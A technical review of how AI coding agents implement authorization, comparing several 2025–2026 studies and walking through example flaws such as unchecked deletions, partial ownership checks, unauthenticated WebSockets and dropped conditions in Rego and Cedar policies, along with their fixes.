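The code also suggests that the agents did not simply forget about ownership. In four of the six applications, the review describes a permission check on deleting or modifying something. For instance, the default-mode applications by Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.5 required permission to delete a document but not to read one. That policy is sensible for a shared library but disastrous for a portal that holds payslips, so someone has to tell the agent which it is building.

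The researcher concludes that models appear unable to work out the necessary authorization logic unless the specification defines it. The checks on deletion are evidence against so strong a conclusion, since nobody had asked for those either. The replay experiment by Deng and colleagues is also evidence against it. For 22 flaws that came from breaking a security rule absent from the request, an agent given the same short request again avoided the flaw in 50 of 66 runs. However, those flaws were of many kinds, and some of the rules, such as hashing passwords, are the same in every application, while rules about who may read a document differ between applications.

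Deng and colleagues audited 200 deployed applications and attributed 55.5% of all flaws to unstated rules of this sort, most often in access control and injection. That share may be too high because they worked from code, comments and change history, so they could have counted a rule as unstated when a developer had stated it in a chat and the agent had ignored it.

The vague prompt also let the agents avoid the problem with the first user by choosing a safer design, which Ong and Vikati's more exact prompt had ruled out. In default mode, GPT 5.5 created its administrators with a setup script that read the account details from the server's settings, so a stranger could not become one by registering first. In plan mode, the same model gave the administrator role to an early registrant and introduced the flaw with simultaneous registrations.

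### Why the two sets of results do not share a scale

All six FastAPI applications passed the ownership test when Ong and Vikati stated the rule, whereas every Datadog application, built from a prompt that omitted it, lacked an ownership check on reads. We would expect these results if stating the rule matters, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to measure the effect. They used different models, applications and frameworks, and Ong and Vikati built each combination three times, while Datadog built each once.

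Ong and Vikati also sent requests and recorded the share of tests passed, whereas Datadog had a model read the code and report what looked wrong. The model usually stopped at eight findings, so a program with twenty flaws could get the same count as one with eight. If an application with the Datadog flaw failed only the IDOR test, it would lose one of Ong and Vikati's 25 tests, or just 4 percentage points.

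The standard of correctness also differed. Ong and Vikati mostly checked rules they had given the agents, while the Datadog reviewer judged the code by a rule the agents had never received, that documents are private to their owners. The six failures out of six therefore measure how often the agents' assumption about who could access documents differed from the reviewer's.

All six applications in Datadog's experiment came from the same prompt, so the experiment cannot support the researcher's further conclusion that the prompt affected security more than the choice of mode did. Testing that would require rebuilding the portal with one sentence added to the prompt, such as the researcher's suggestion that "documents must be only visible to their owner", and sending the same requests to both versions. Ong and Vikati could run the opposite comparison by deleting the access rules from their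 six prompts and keeping their tests.

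## Checks present on some endpoints and missing on others

An agent can write a correct authorization check and still leave it off an endpoint that needs it. This problem, *partial coverage*, seems to have been rare in Ong and Vikati's small application, where the prompts repeated the access rules as new endpoints came up. Three security companies reported more serious gaps between January and July 2026. Tenzai says it gave its agents detailed guidance about access, DryRun Security gave no security guidance, and Theori's prompts ranged from a careful specification to a one-line request. In its audit, each company used a product it sells for finding software flaws, so each had a commercial interest in finding many.

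### Two flaws in Tenzai's online shops

In December 2025, Tenzai had Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin each build a shop, a forum and a file server from the same prompts and with the same technologies. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications. xhack-net's blog summary, *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin. Tenzai's Head-to-Head Test of Five Vibe-Coders*, lists 13 each for Codex, Cursor and Replit, 14 for Devin and 16 for Claude Code.

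None of the 69 was an exploitable case of SQL injection or of cross-site scripting, in which text that an attacker submits runs as code in another visitor's browser. Tenzai's researchers explain in the abstract of an October 2026 talk that the agents consistently used parameterized queries, which guard against SQL injection (AppSec Day Israel, 2026). The agents often failed to clean the text that users submitted, but they displayed it through web frameworks that made it harmless. A framework can do this on every page without the agent having to remember, but it can't supply an application's access rules.

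Authorization went worse, and the accounts of the study describe two flaws in detail. One was in the shop that Claude Code built. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces the PHP code for deleting a product, which would look roughly like this in Python:

```python
@app.delete("/products/<int:product_id>")
def delete_product(product_id):
    product = get_product(product_id)
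    user = logged_in_user()            # None if nobody has logged in
    if user:                           # so a logged-out visitor skips the check
        if user.role != "admin" and product.seller_id != user.id:
            abort(403)
    return remove(product)
```

The code checks permissions only for users who have logged in. An administrator can delete any product, a seller can delete only their own, and other logged-in users get a 403. A visitor who has not logged in skips the check and can delete any product. The 12 test cases for the invoice service would miss this kind of flaw because all of their callers had logged in. To catch it, a tester would need to add a fourth caller who had not logged in.

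The other flaw was in Codex's shop. The endpoint that returned orders checked ownership only if the caller had the role "shopper", as xhack-net describes it:

```python
@app.get("/orders/<int:order_id>")
@login_required
def read_order(order_id):
    order = get_order(order_id)
    if current_user.role == "shopper" and order.shopper_id != current_user.id:
        abort(403)
    return show(order)                 # every other role can read every order
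```

Shoppers could not read each other's orders, so the most obvious test for IDOR would pass, but a user with any other role, such as a seller, could read every order in the shop.

Both programs specify whom to restrict and let everyone else through, which is the opposite of denying by default. The safer version of the deletion code specifies whom to allow:

```python
    may_delete = user and (user.role == "admin" or product.seller_id == user.id)
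    if not may_delete:
        abort(403)
```

Both endpoints had an authorization check, but each check covered some callers and missed others. A reviewer who only counted endpoints with a check would have counted both as protected.

### Which rules Tenzai had stated

Tenzai's researchers describe their prompts as "security neutral", meaning that they specified exact functions and gave no security guidelines. Such prompts, like Ong and Vikati's, could still state access rules as features. The researchers write that the agents managed basic authorization reasonably well but struggled with more complex logic, "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". The prompts therefore stated at least some access rules, but the abstract from AppSec Day Israel does not quote them.

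Other accounts disagree about why the two flaws occurred. @IT's *99%の組織が直面「バイブコーディングが量産する脆弱なコード」 その具体例と理由、回避策* (2026) presents both as failures to follow clear instructions, while xhack-net groups them with features that were missing because nobody had asked for them.

According to a comment in the deletion code, an administrator can delete any product and a seller can delete only their own. Claude Code either took this role and ownership rule from the prompt or worked it out for itself. If the rule was in the prompt, the agent broke it, since a visitor who has not logged in is neither an administrator nor the product's seller. But the rule covers such visitors only by implication. A sentence like "Nobody else may delete a product" would have covered them explicitly.

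It is less clear why Codex got the orders wrong. A shop usually has to show sellers some orders so that they can ship the goods. If the prompt said only that shoppers may see their own orders, Codex had to guess which orders sellers may see, and it guessed badly. If the prompt also specified which orders a seller may see, Codex ignored that instruction.

Tenzai's general statement is still important evidence that agents sometimes break stated access rules, because the researchers knew what they had asked for. The evidence that the flaws exist is stronger, because the researchers combined code scanners with attacks by their own hacking agent and by Claude Code, and a person verified every finding. The deletion flaw is also obvious from the code. The October abstract reports 70 vulnerabilities and earlier accounts report 69, but the difference is too small to matter here.

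None of these accounts gives the number of authorization flaws or the number of endpoints that needed a check, so we cannot calculate how often the agents failed. Tenzai also did not build the same shops without the access rules, so we do not know how many more flaws there would have been.

Tenzai's prompts didn't say that the quantity in an order must be positive, and four of the five agents let a shopper order a negative number of items, which produced a negative total. Only Codex enforced this unstated rule, but it was also the agent that exposed all the orders.

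Tenzai later tried adding general security instructions to the prompts, having another agent insert security requirements, and having the coding agent review its own work. The researchers write that these techniques solved many but not all of the problems. They give no figures in the abstract and do not say whether authorization improved.

### The route that DryRun's agents left open

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes DryRun Security's March 2026 audit, in which Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each built a web application for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. DryRun wrote realistic product specifications and added no security guidance. The specifications may have included access rules as features, but the article quotes none. The audit therefore doesn't show how well agents follow stated rules, but it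 gives a baseline for how consistently they apply protections that nobody requested.

All three games used *middleware*, code that runs before the function that answers a request. An agent can write a login check once as middleware and attach it to many endpoints. The agents did this correctly for ordinary requests, in which the browser sends a request and the server answers.

A multiplayer game also needs a *WebSocket*, a connection that stays open so that the browser and the server can send each other messages at any time. The browser opens it with a request to upgrade an ordinary connection. Many servers handle that request in separate code, where middleware attached to the ordinary endpoints never runs, so the programmer has to call the login check there too. None of the three agents did, and every finished game accepted WebSocket connections from people who had not logged in.

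This was a failure of authentication, but it also undermines authorization. Suppose the invoice service used a WebSocket to show live changes to an invoice. Without a login check, the server would have no verified identity to compare with the invoice's owner. It could refuse everyone or trust whatever user number the browser sent, which an attacker can change.

The agents made a similar mistake with rate limiting, which slows down callers who send too many requests. They wrote middleware for it in every application but never connected it. A developer who searched the code for a rate limiter or a login check would find one and might assume it was working.

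In its first set of changes to the game, Claude Code added an endpoint that let people destroy data without logging in. It added an IDOR in the second set, and both flaws were still there at the end.

DryRun's headline numbers are less informative about coverage. The company scanned 30 sets of changes and found at least one vulnerability in 26 of them. Including scans of whole applications before and after the work, it ran 38 scans and found 143 issues. The six finished applications had a total of 53 issues, so the 143 includes issues that the agents later fixed, and possibly some that were counted more than once. The starting project for the allergy application also had nine issues before the agents began work. The finished versions had 13, 11 and 8, so Codex's version, with 8, had one fewer than the starting project.

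DryRun used the code-review product it sells to find these issues. Neither Help Net Security nor TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), which reports the company's announcement, describes anyone confirming them by hand, so the totals depend heavily on how well the product works. The WebSocket finding is easier to trust because it is specific enough that anyone running one of the games could check it by opening a connection without logging in.

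### What Theori's 11% and 28% measure

Theori's full results appear in *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, published under the name of its testing product, Xint. The researchers used three kinds of prompt. One was a careful specification for a URL shortener, and another asked for "a simple board" (a message board) without any security guidance. The third had AI redesign and harden Gnuboard7, a large content management system originally built by people (Leano, *Xint Research*, 2026). The researchers do not quote any access rules from these prompts.

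Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built the 27 small applications. The researchers had expected many IDOR flaws but found few, because the models consistently added the right ownership checks in simple cases. For example, the models generally stopped users from editing each other's posts. Message boards are familiar applications, so a model can default to letting everyone read a post but only its author edit it. The document portal in Datadog's experiment had no such obvious default for who may read a document.

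The large system had harder rules. In the researchers' example, a user who manages board X but not board Y can still edit board Y. The code may well check that the caller is a manager without checking which board they manage. That would satisfy a rule about managers in general, but the intended rule depends on whether the user manages that particular board.

Authorization flaws, including IDOR, were 22 of the 196 findings in the small applications (11%) and 66 of the 238 in the large one (28%). The researchers conclude that detailed authorization "breaks as the app grows". But these percentages also depend on how many other flaws were found. The small applications had 71 findings about overloading the server, and the large one had only 22. Without that category, the authorization shares would be 18% and 31%, a much smaller relative difference.

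A failure rate per endpoint needs a different denominator, the number of endpoints in each application that require an authorization check. The researchers do not report this number, so the large system's rate could be higher or lower than that of the small applications. Suppose the 27 small applications had 10 of these endpoints each, and each finding concerned one endpoint. Their failure rate would be 22 out of 270, or about 8%. If the large system had 400 such endpoints, its rate would be 66 out of 400, or about 17%. If it had 1,000, its rate would be about 7%.

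The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge. It included only one large application, which differed from the others in more than size. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, Theori moved that application to a new architecture and then asked AI to harden it, so some of its 66 authorization flaws could have come from the older code. The 11% figure also combines the carefully specified URL shorteners with the casually requested message boards, so readers can't tell from it whether the better specification helped.

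Theori's descriptions of its findings conflict as well. Xint's download page calls every finding "proven exploitable", and the report's methods section describes a similar process. But in a section on caveats, the researchers call the 434 findings "not exploit-proven" and explain that they did not run them as live attacks. They also write there that they discarded about 4% of the initial findings in each group, but their counts fell from 253 to 238 for the large system, or 6%, and from 260 to 196 for the small applications, or 25%. The figures may describe different stages of filtering. The safest reading is that the 434 are flaws that looked real to a skeptical reader of the code. Theori offers its supporting material on request, which could settle some of these questions.

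### How small error rates add up

A larger application can be more likely to have a gap even if the agent is just as careful with each endpoint. Suppose an agent has probability *p* of getting the check right on each endpoint, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all *n* endpoints right is then *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.98, that chance is about 82% for 10 endpoints, 36% for 50, and 13% for 100.

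| Endpoints | Average number wrong | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.2% |

The agent would need to get each endpoint right about 99.8% of the time to have a 90% chance of getting all 50 right. For 300 endpoints, it would need about 99.96%. Testing only a few endpoints cannot distinguish these rates from 98%.

Theori's researchers suggest two explanations for the flaws in the large system. The first is that when a rule covers hundreds of endpoints, "a few sites always slip through". The arithmetic supports only this explanation, since even a constant error rate would produce some omissions across that many endpoints. The second is that the AI stopped checking access to individual objects beyond some level of complexity, which would mean the error rate rises with the size of the application. Developers mainly need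 a way to catch omissions if the error rate is constant, but if agents lose track of complicated rules, developers also need to state those rules more clearly or simplify them.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they often are not. Suppose all 50 endpoints use one shared component to enforce the rule, and the agent gets that component right with probability 0.98. Then there is a 98% chance that all 50 are right and a 2% chance that all 50 are wrong. The average number of wrong endpoints is still one, but the chance of a fully correct application rises from 36% to 98%.

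Agents could instead always get 49 of the endpoints right and always leave the check off the fiftieth. They would be right on 98% of endpoints but never produce a fully correct application. DryRun's games look more like this case, because agents from three companies all left the same route open. An average success rate would hide that pattern, and rebuilding the game and choosing the best version probably wouldn't close the route.

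Errors can also be correlated when endpoints share no component. An agent that writes a new endpoint by copying an old one will copy its mistakes, and an agent that misunderstands a rule may misapply it everywhere. So the 36% illustrates how errors accumulate and is not a forecast for a real application with 50 endpoints.

A mistake in a shared component exposes every endpoint that uses it, but it is also much easier to find. If the component lets a customer open a stranger's invoice, a tester can discover this by sending one forbidden request to almost any endpoint. With 50 separate checks, the tester has to send a forbidden request for each one.

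### Checks in handlers, middleware and database queries

An agent can put an authorization check in three main places. The first is the *handler*, the function that answers requests to one endpoint. The handler has all the information the decision needs, including the caller, the action and the particular invoice. But each new handler needs its own check, and functional tests do not reveal a missing one.

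The shared function in the corrected invoice program, `invoice_for`, reduces this risk, especially if handlers can't get an invoice any other way. In that case, if an agent forgets to call it, the endpoint has no invoice to return, even to the invoice's owner, so an ordinary functional test exposes the omission.

Middleware can protect a new endpoint without any action by its author. In Flask, this code requires a login for everything except two named endpoints:

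```python
@app.before_request
def require_login():
    if request.endpoint in {"login", "register"}:
        return
    if not current_user.is_authenticated:
        abort(401)                     # 401: the caller has not logged in
```

With this in place, the deletion flaw in Claude Code's shop would have been harmless, because logged-out visitors could not have reached the faulty code. It would not have fixed the problem with Codex's orders, because the sellers were logged in. Middleware can enforce some role rules in the same way, for example by reserving every address that begins with `/admin` for administrators.

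Ownership rules are harder to enforce in middleware, because it runs before the handler has loaded the object. The middleware could look up an invoice from the number in the URL. But an endpoint that exports several invoices at once may receive their numbers in the request body, so the middleware would have to know how each endpoint identifies its objects. DryRun's games also show that middleware doesn't protect routes that bypass it.

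The third place is the database query. A handler can ask for "invoice 523 if it belongs to this customer" instead of "invoice 523", but the agent must then remember the extra condition in every query. Some databases can add it automatically. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the feature is *row-level security*, and a rule for reading invoices could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

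CREATE POLICY read_invoices ON invoices FOR SELECT
USING (
  owner_id = current_setting('app.user_id')::int
  OR current_setting('app.is_admin')::boolean
);
```

The database now applies the ownership rule whenever the application reads from this table, whether the request came through an ordinary endpoint, an export or a WebSocket. With this rule, the unprotected download endpoint in the first version of the invoice program would not have returned an invoice to anyone but its owner. Updates and deletes need their own policies, and until someone writes them, those operations will change no rows.

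This protection also has gaps. The application has to give the database the caller's number on every request, and if it leaves the previous caller's number in place, the database applies the wrong person's rights. PostgreSQL normally skips the policies for the account that owns the table, and applications often connect with that account. The database also can't distinguish between actions that use the same query. If the company let customers view an invoice on screen but not download it, a policy couldn't enforce that rule, because both actions read the same row. A mistake in a policy affects every endpoint, so leaving out the line about administrators would stop administrators from reading customers' invoices anywhere in the application.

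OpenSourceMalware, a security site, lists both missing and overly permissive row-level security among the recurring flaws in applications built with AI tools.

| Where the check is | What protects a new endpoint if its author adds nothing | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each handler | Nothing | A handler without the check |
| Middleware | Login rules, and role rules based on the address | Ownership rules, and routes that bypass the middleware |
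| Row-level security | The ownership rule for each row | Database accounts that skip the policies, and different actions that use the same query |

The three work well together. Middleware can require a login, a shared function can decide which actions each caller may perform, and the database can limit the damage if a handler skips that function.

A prompt can also specify where the code must enforce a rule. For the invoice service, a developer could add, "Handlers must get invoices only through `invoice_for`, and this includes exports and WebSocket messages." An agent that followed this would have to apply the rule on the routes where DryRun's agents omitted their login check. None of the three companies reports testing such an instruction, so its effect on coverage is unknown.

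## Ownership conditions lost when a written policy becomes code

Even when the prompt states an access rule in full, the model can mistranslate it into code, so a function that every endpoint shares can still enforce the wrong rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) studied this translation step separately in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, giving a model one written access rule at a time and asking only for the matching code.

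### 372 sentences translated into Rego

The model wrote the rules in *Rego*, a language for keeping access rules outside the application. A separate program, Open Policy Agent, reads them. For each request, the application sends Open Policy Agent a description of the request, which is available to the rules as `input`. Open Policy Agent returns a decision, which the application must enforce.

The researchers took the sentences from ACRE, an established collection of 485 access-control statements, and kept the 372 whose annotations identify a subject, an action and a resource. They used Anthropic's Claude, at a setting that makes its output as repeatable as possible.

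The baseline was a single prompt that asked Claude to translate the policy into valid Rego that denies access by default, stay as close as possible to the original meaning, and return only the code. Claude returned code for 77 of the 372 sentences. The researchers then checked the rules in which a lost detail matters most.

| Kind of rule | Typical wording | Faulty translations |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | "not allowed to change" | 5 of 8 (62.5%) |
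| Ownership condition | "their own records" | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Status condition | "pending" | 4 of 9 (44%) |

The code for the faulty ownership and status rules left out the condition altogether, so it granted access to more people or more objects than the sentence did. With so few rules, the percentages are very rough, and the 95% confidence interval for ownership runs from about 15% to 95%. The experiment shows that Claude can lose a condition the sentence plainly states, but not how often it does. In SecurityWeek's *Silent Drift*, Gupta adds that models often drop time limits and approvals too, which makes temporary access permanent.

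### The assigned nurse

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy describe one error in which the model replaces a particular person with that person's role. For example, a policy refers to "the assigned nurse", but the model's code checks only whether the user is a nurse. Here are two possible translations of "The assigned nurse may read a patient's record."

| Wrong: any nurse | Right: this patient's nurse |
|---|---|
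| `allow if {` | `allow if {` |
| `input.action == "read"` | `input.action == "read"` |
| `input.resource.type == "patient_record"` | `input.resource.type == "patient_record"` |
| `input.subject.role == "nurse"` | `input.subject.role == "nurse"` |
| | `input.subject.id == input.resource.assigned_nurse` |
| `}` | `}` |

A rule applies only if every line inside the braces is true. This request separates the two versions:

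```json
{
  "action": "read",
  "subject":  {"id": "nurse-7", "role": "nurse"},
  "resource": {"type": "patient_record", "assigned_nurse": "nurse-4"}
}
```

If nurse 7 requests the record of a patient assigned to nurse 4, the correct rule refuses, but the rule without the ownership condition allows it. Both rules compile and give the right answer when nurse 4 or a receptionist requests the record, so only a request from another nurse exposes the error.

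The sentence contains a role rule and a rule much like an ownership rule, since "assigned" links the nurse to one record as "own" links a customer to an invoice. The wrong translation keeps the role rule but omits the nurse's link to the record. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy call this a recurring failure but do not count it separately, so none of the three percentages measures it.

### Why refusing by default is not a prohibition

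Rego files usually contain the line `default allow := false`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples*, this line makes `allow` false instead of undefined when none of its rules apply. All 77 baseline translations handled this default correctly. But for five of the eight prohibitions, Claude wrote no rule that denied anything, and often relied on the default alone.

Suppose the invoice company has two rules, "Customers may read their own invoices" and "Suspended customers may not read invoices." A model that treats the default as enough for the second rule will write only this:

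```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "read"
    input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
}
```

A suspended customer who asks for their own invoice satisfies the `allow` rule, so the default never comes into play. The prohibition needs code of its own:

```rego
default allow := false

deny if {
    input.action == "read"
    input.subject.suspended
}

allow if {
    input.action == "read"
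    input.resource.owner == input.subject.id
    not deny
}
```

The line `not deny` is necessary because Rego does not treat the name `deny` specially. If neither the `allow` rule nor the application checks `deny`, the prohibition has no effect.

The researchers' verdict on the five prohibitions is a little harsh because they translated each sentence separately. On its own, a file that refuses every request also refuses the forbidden one. It becomes wrong when combined with a rule that grants access, as it would be in any real system.

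### Translating in stages

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's own system uses the same model but divides the work:

1. Claude decides whether the text states an access rule, replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for, and splits compound sentences. A sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two rules.
2. It fills in six fields for each rule: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose.
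3. The system compares the fields with a schema, the organization's list of valid roles, resources and other values. It stops if the subject, action or resource is missing.
4. Claude writes Rego from the fields and the schema. A compiler and a style checker send any errors back to it, for up to three rounds.
5. Two fixed checks return to the original sentence. If it has a phrase like "their own records" but the code doesn't compare the owner with the caller, Claude must correct the code. The other check does the same for status words such as "pending".
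6. The system generates requests that the rule should allow and requests that it should refuse, then runs them as tests.

A translation counted as correct if it compiled, satisfied the style checker and passed both kinds of test.

| Result | Single prompt | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code, all 372 sentences | 57 (15.3%) | 187 (50.3%) |
| Correct code, the 77 sentences the baseline translated | 57 (74.0%) | 70 (90.9%) |
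| Prohibitions with an active deny rule | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership conditions present | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status conditions present | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The system produced correct code for 3.3 times as many sentences as the baseline, which was a single prompt. Most of that advantage comes from the 295 sentences for which the baseline returned no code, and a developer who got no code would probably have asked again. On the 77 sentences that both methods translated, the system still did better, but by a much smaller margin.

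The system also has drawbacks. It needs several model calls per sentence, and each organization has to maintain a schema. It rejected 166 of the 372 sentences for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the collection's annotations supplied all three. Somebody would have to rewrite those sentences or code them by hand. One prohibition was still wrong, despite the paper's statement that its safeguards reduced these failures to zero.

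The perfect scores for ownership and status are less impressive than they look, because step 5 searches for the same conditions that the researchers then counted. Step 5 also might not catch the nurse error. "Assigned" isn't like the ownership phrases or status words the researchers list, so enforcing the requirement that the nurse be assigned to the patient depends on Claude putting it in the condition field and then using it.

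The tests can miss errors in the generated rule. If the rule allows a test request that should be refused, the system treats the test as wrong and changes the request until the rule refuses it. Suppose Claude has written the wrong nurse rule and proposes a correct test, in which nurse 7 asks for nurse 4's patient. The rule allows the request, so the system might change nurse 7 into a receptionist. The test would then pass, but the rule would still be wrong. The scores also depend heavily on how the tests are written. In Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), an earlier account of the system, the same 371 policies passed 82.2% of the tests of allowed requests when a model wrote the tests, but only 62.1% when fixed rules did.

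A better check compares the code with the sentence it came from. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, had a model fill in a template, from which an ordinary program generated the policy. Their system then wrote each rule back as an English sentence and asked a model whether the source stated it. Of 714 source sentences, the system translated 683 (95.7%) faithfully. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 it had mistranslated. By contrast, tests of a policy's structure caught only 9.2% of the errors that the researchers planted in an earlier system's output.

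Even an accurate translation of a policy can lose a condition when it is exported. Habib and colleagues export their policies to a language that cannot express conditions, so the exporter writes them as comments, which the enforcing program ignores. The researchers also offer a strict export that omits conditional permissions, so requests that depend on those permissions fail.

### Larger tests in Cedar

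Two studies of Cedar, another policy language, avoid the weak tests and tiny samples. Cedar comes with a tool that can compare two policies over every possible request instead of a few examples.

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) wrote reference policies for 200 requirements and asked GPT-6-Luna to translate each requirement directly. The model's policy matched the reference exactly in 132 cases (66%). In their running example, which closely resembles the nurse example, band members may download tracks from their own band's album, but a check for the role "band member" would let a member of any band download them.

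Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, found a lower success rate with stronger models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar for at least 97% of 375 requirements, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's met the whole requirement. Granting too much access was the more common error for both. The requirements combine several conditions and exceptions, and a language model helped build the checks that define success, so some policies counted as failures could be reasonable readings of ambiguous text. Still, the models had difficulty implementing the rules, even though they could clearly write valid Cedar.

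A condition can disappear when a model splits a rule. In one of the requirements, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours, and only for approved invoices, unless they are on the corporate network. The exception is meant to waive only the approval. A natural translation has one rule for approved invoices during business hours and a second for managers on the corporate network. The second rule doesn't repeat the business-hours condition, so a manager on that network can issue payments at midnight. The corrected version adds a `forbid` rule for all payments outside business hours, which in Cedar, unlike in Rego, automatically overrides any permission.

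### From policy languages to ordinary code

The nurse error can also occur in application code that uses no policy language. In Python, the wrong check would be `current_user.role != "nurse"` and the right one `current_user.id != record.assigned_nurse_id`. Real applications have such flaws. Of the 30 published flaws that Duarte and colleagues collected, some involved a missing check and others a check on the wrong user, object or scope. The shop that Codex built in the Tenzai study had a related fault, since its code used the caller's role to decide whether to check ownership.

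Prohibitions can fail in ordinary code as well, though for a different reason. A Python function runs from top to bottom, so an early permission can skip a later prohibition:

```python
if current_user.is_admin:
    return show(invoice)        # the next rule never runs for administrators
if invoice.on_legal_hold:
    abort(403)
```

If nobody may read an invoice under legal hold, this code is wrong, although both rules are present.

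The error rates are less likely to carry over. Most of Ong and Vikati's applications passed the ownership test, whereas the Rego code Claude wrote from a single prompt kept 2 of 5 ownership conditions. Both samples are small, but the Rego prompt's lack of a schema is a plausible reason for a difference. Without a schema, Claude could not know whether records would have an owner field. An agent that builds an application also designs its database and can add that field.

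Existing code can also supply the terms a model needs to write an authorization condition. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes an official security patch that used the wrong identifiers in a permission check and so blocked legitimate work on prescriptions. Several of the models' patches called the application's own permission function with the correct identifiers.

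Even with a database, the model may still choose the wrong relationship. In tests with invented sharing arrangements, *BACGUARD* (2026) found that a rule comparing the caller only with the owner blocked 3 of 5 legitimate requests, because it didn't use the records showing who else had access.

Stating a rule in the specification doesn't guarantee that ordinary code will implement it, either. The clearest evidence comes from network protocols. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Claude models wrote DNS software, which translates internet names into addresses. The specification included a general rule that a server may provide information only about its own part of the name system, which is a kind of ownership rule. An attack that broke this rule succeeded in 2 of 12 runs. After the researchers added a worked example of the attack, the attack again succeeded in 2 of 12 runs.

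When researchers deleted a rule about overlapping pieces of a message from a different protocol's specification, the corresponding attacks succeeded in 4 of 76 runs, compared with 0 of 84 when the specification stated the rule. Stating the rule seems to have helped a little, but the models usually wrote the check without it. They would be less likely to guess an application's access rules.

### Ten programs from a numbered specification

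Much more exact wording produced a perfect result in Di Santi (2026), in *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code*. The specification has numbered requirements and a fixed table of nine rules. A request gets DENY if any matching rule says DENY, ALLOW if a matching rule says ALLOW and none says DENY, and DENY if no rule matches. Four of the rules are:

| Rule | Effect | Request | Network and hours |
|---|---|---|---|
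| P1 | ALLOW | Alice reads the quarterly report | corporate or VPN, 8 to 18 |
| P3 | DENY | Alice reads the payroll report | any |
| P8 | ALLOW | Dave approves system settings | corporate, 8 to 18 |
| P9 | DENY | Dave approves system settings | any |

P8 and P9 are designed to conflict, and P9 must override P8. GPT-5.6 Luna generated ten programs from this specification without seeing any earlier version. It wrote them in LLVM IR, a low-level language that compilers normally produce. All ten programs gave the expected answer to all 1,020 test requests.

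P3 doesn't change the outcome, because no rule lets Alice read the payroll report and access is already denied by default. P9 does, because without it Dave could approve settings from the corporate network during the permitted hours. The specification states both the default and what happens when a permission and a prohibition conflict, which answers the question Claude got wrong in the Rego experiment.

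The tests are less demanding than their number suggests. The specification allows only 2,592 valid combinations of person, resource, action, network and hour. The rules grant 66 of these requests, so a program that refused every valid request would be right 97.5% of the time. Only 11 requests depend on DENY overriding ALLOW. If the 1,000 random tests drew evenly from the valid requests, about 25 would be requests that should be allowed, and about 4 would depend on that override. Testing all 2,592 would have been easy and much more convincing. Even if all ten programs were perfect, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%.

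The task was also easier than the nurse example. The policy names four individuals and has no ownership or assignment relation that the code could lose. The specification states that P9 overrides P8, and the generation prompt tells the model to check that case. Di Santi did not try a looser version of the same policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much the exact wording contributed.

The Cedar studies varied the amount of detail in their prompts. Zhou and colleagues gave a small model 256 requirements from one organization. It wrote 20 correct policies when given only the schema, and 149 when also given a list of what the policy must allow and refuse. That increase overstates the benefit for a developer, since the list was also the standard for grading. Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 similar lists for 100 tasks. It wrote 84 fully correct policies with the lists and 85 without them,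 but the average number of violations fell from 15.58 to 0.27. When the model was also shown its errors and the direction in which to correct them, it completed all 100 tasks.

A developer could write the nurse rule the same way: "A nurse may read a patient record only if its `assigned_nurse_id` equals the nurse's user ID; no other rule lets a nurse read it." This wording specifies both sides of the comparison and rules out the role test. But the person who writes or approves the rule can still get it wrong. AutoCedar breaks a requirement into small conditions, has a person or another model approve each one, and then checks the finished policy against them. Its policies matched the reference policy in 178 of the 200 cases, up from 132. Three runs did not finish, and the other 19 policies were wrong because the approved conditions were wrong. In 17 of those, the conditions required the policy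 to grant access that the reference policy refused.

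## Generic reminders and named weaknesses in benchmarks

A developer who has not written out the access rules can still ask for secure code or list weaknesses to avoid. Researchers have tested both kinds of reminder on hundreds of tasks at a time, checking separately whether the code works and whether an attack succeeds. The reminders often made the code more secure. But where researchers reported authorization results separately, the reminders helped much less with authorization than with flaws like path traversal, which a programmer can fix without knowing which user owns which data.

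### BaxBench and its three prompts

Vero and colleagues released BaxBench in February 2025. It has 28 scenarios, including a wiki, a shopping cart and a service for storing secrets. Models write each one in 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The programs are small, with about two endpoints each. The prompt specifies every endpoint's address, input and responses exactly.

The researchers start each program in an isolated container, send it ordinary requests, and then attack it with exploits that security experts wrote for that scenario. The exploits cover an average of 3.3 kinds of weakness per scenario. A program counts as correct and secure only if it passes every functional test and no exploit succeeds, so a program that refused everyone would get no credit.

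The generic reminder is an instruction to use "best practices for security". The named-weakness reminder adds an instruction to make the code "secure w.r.t. the following vulnerabilities", followed by the list for that scenario.

In the original experiment with 11 models and no reminder, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 35% of its programs correct and secure. OpenAI's o1 wrote working programs for more of the tasks (60%), but fewer of them were secure. Exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs overall.

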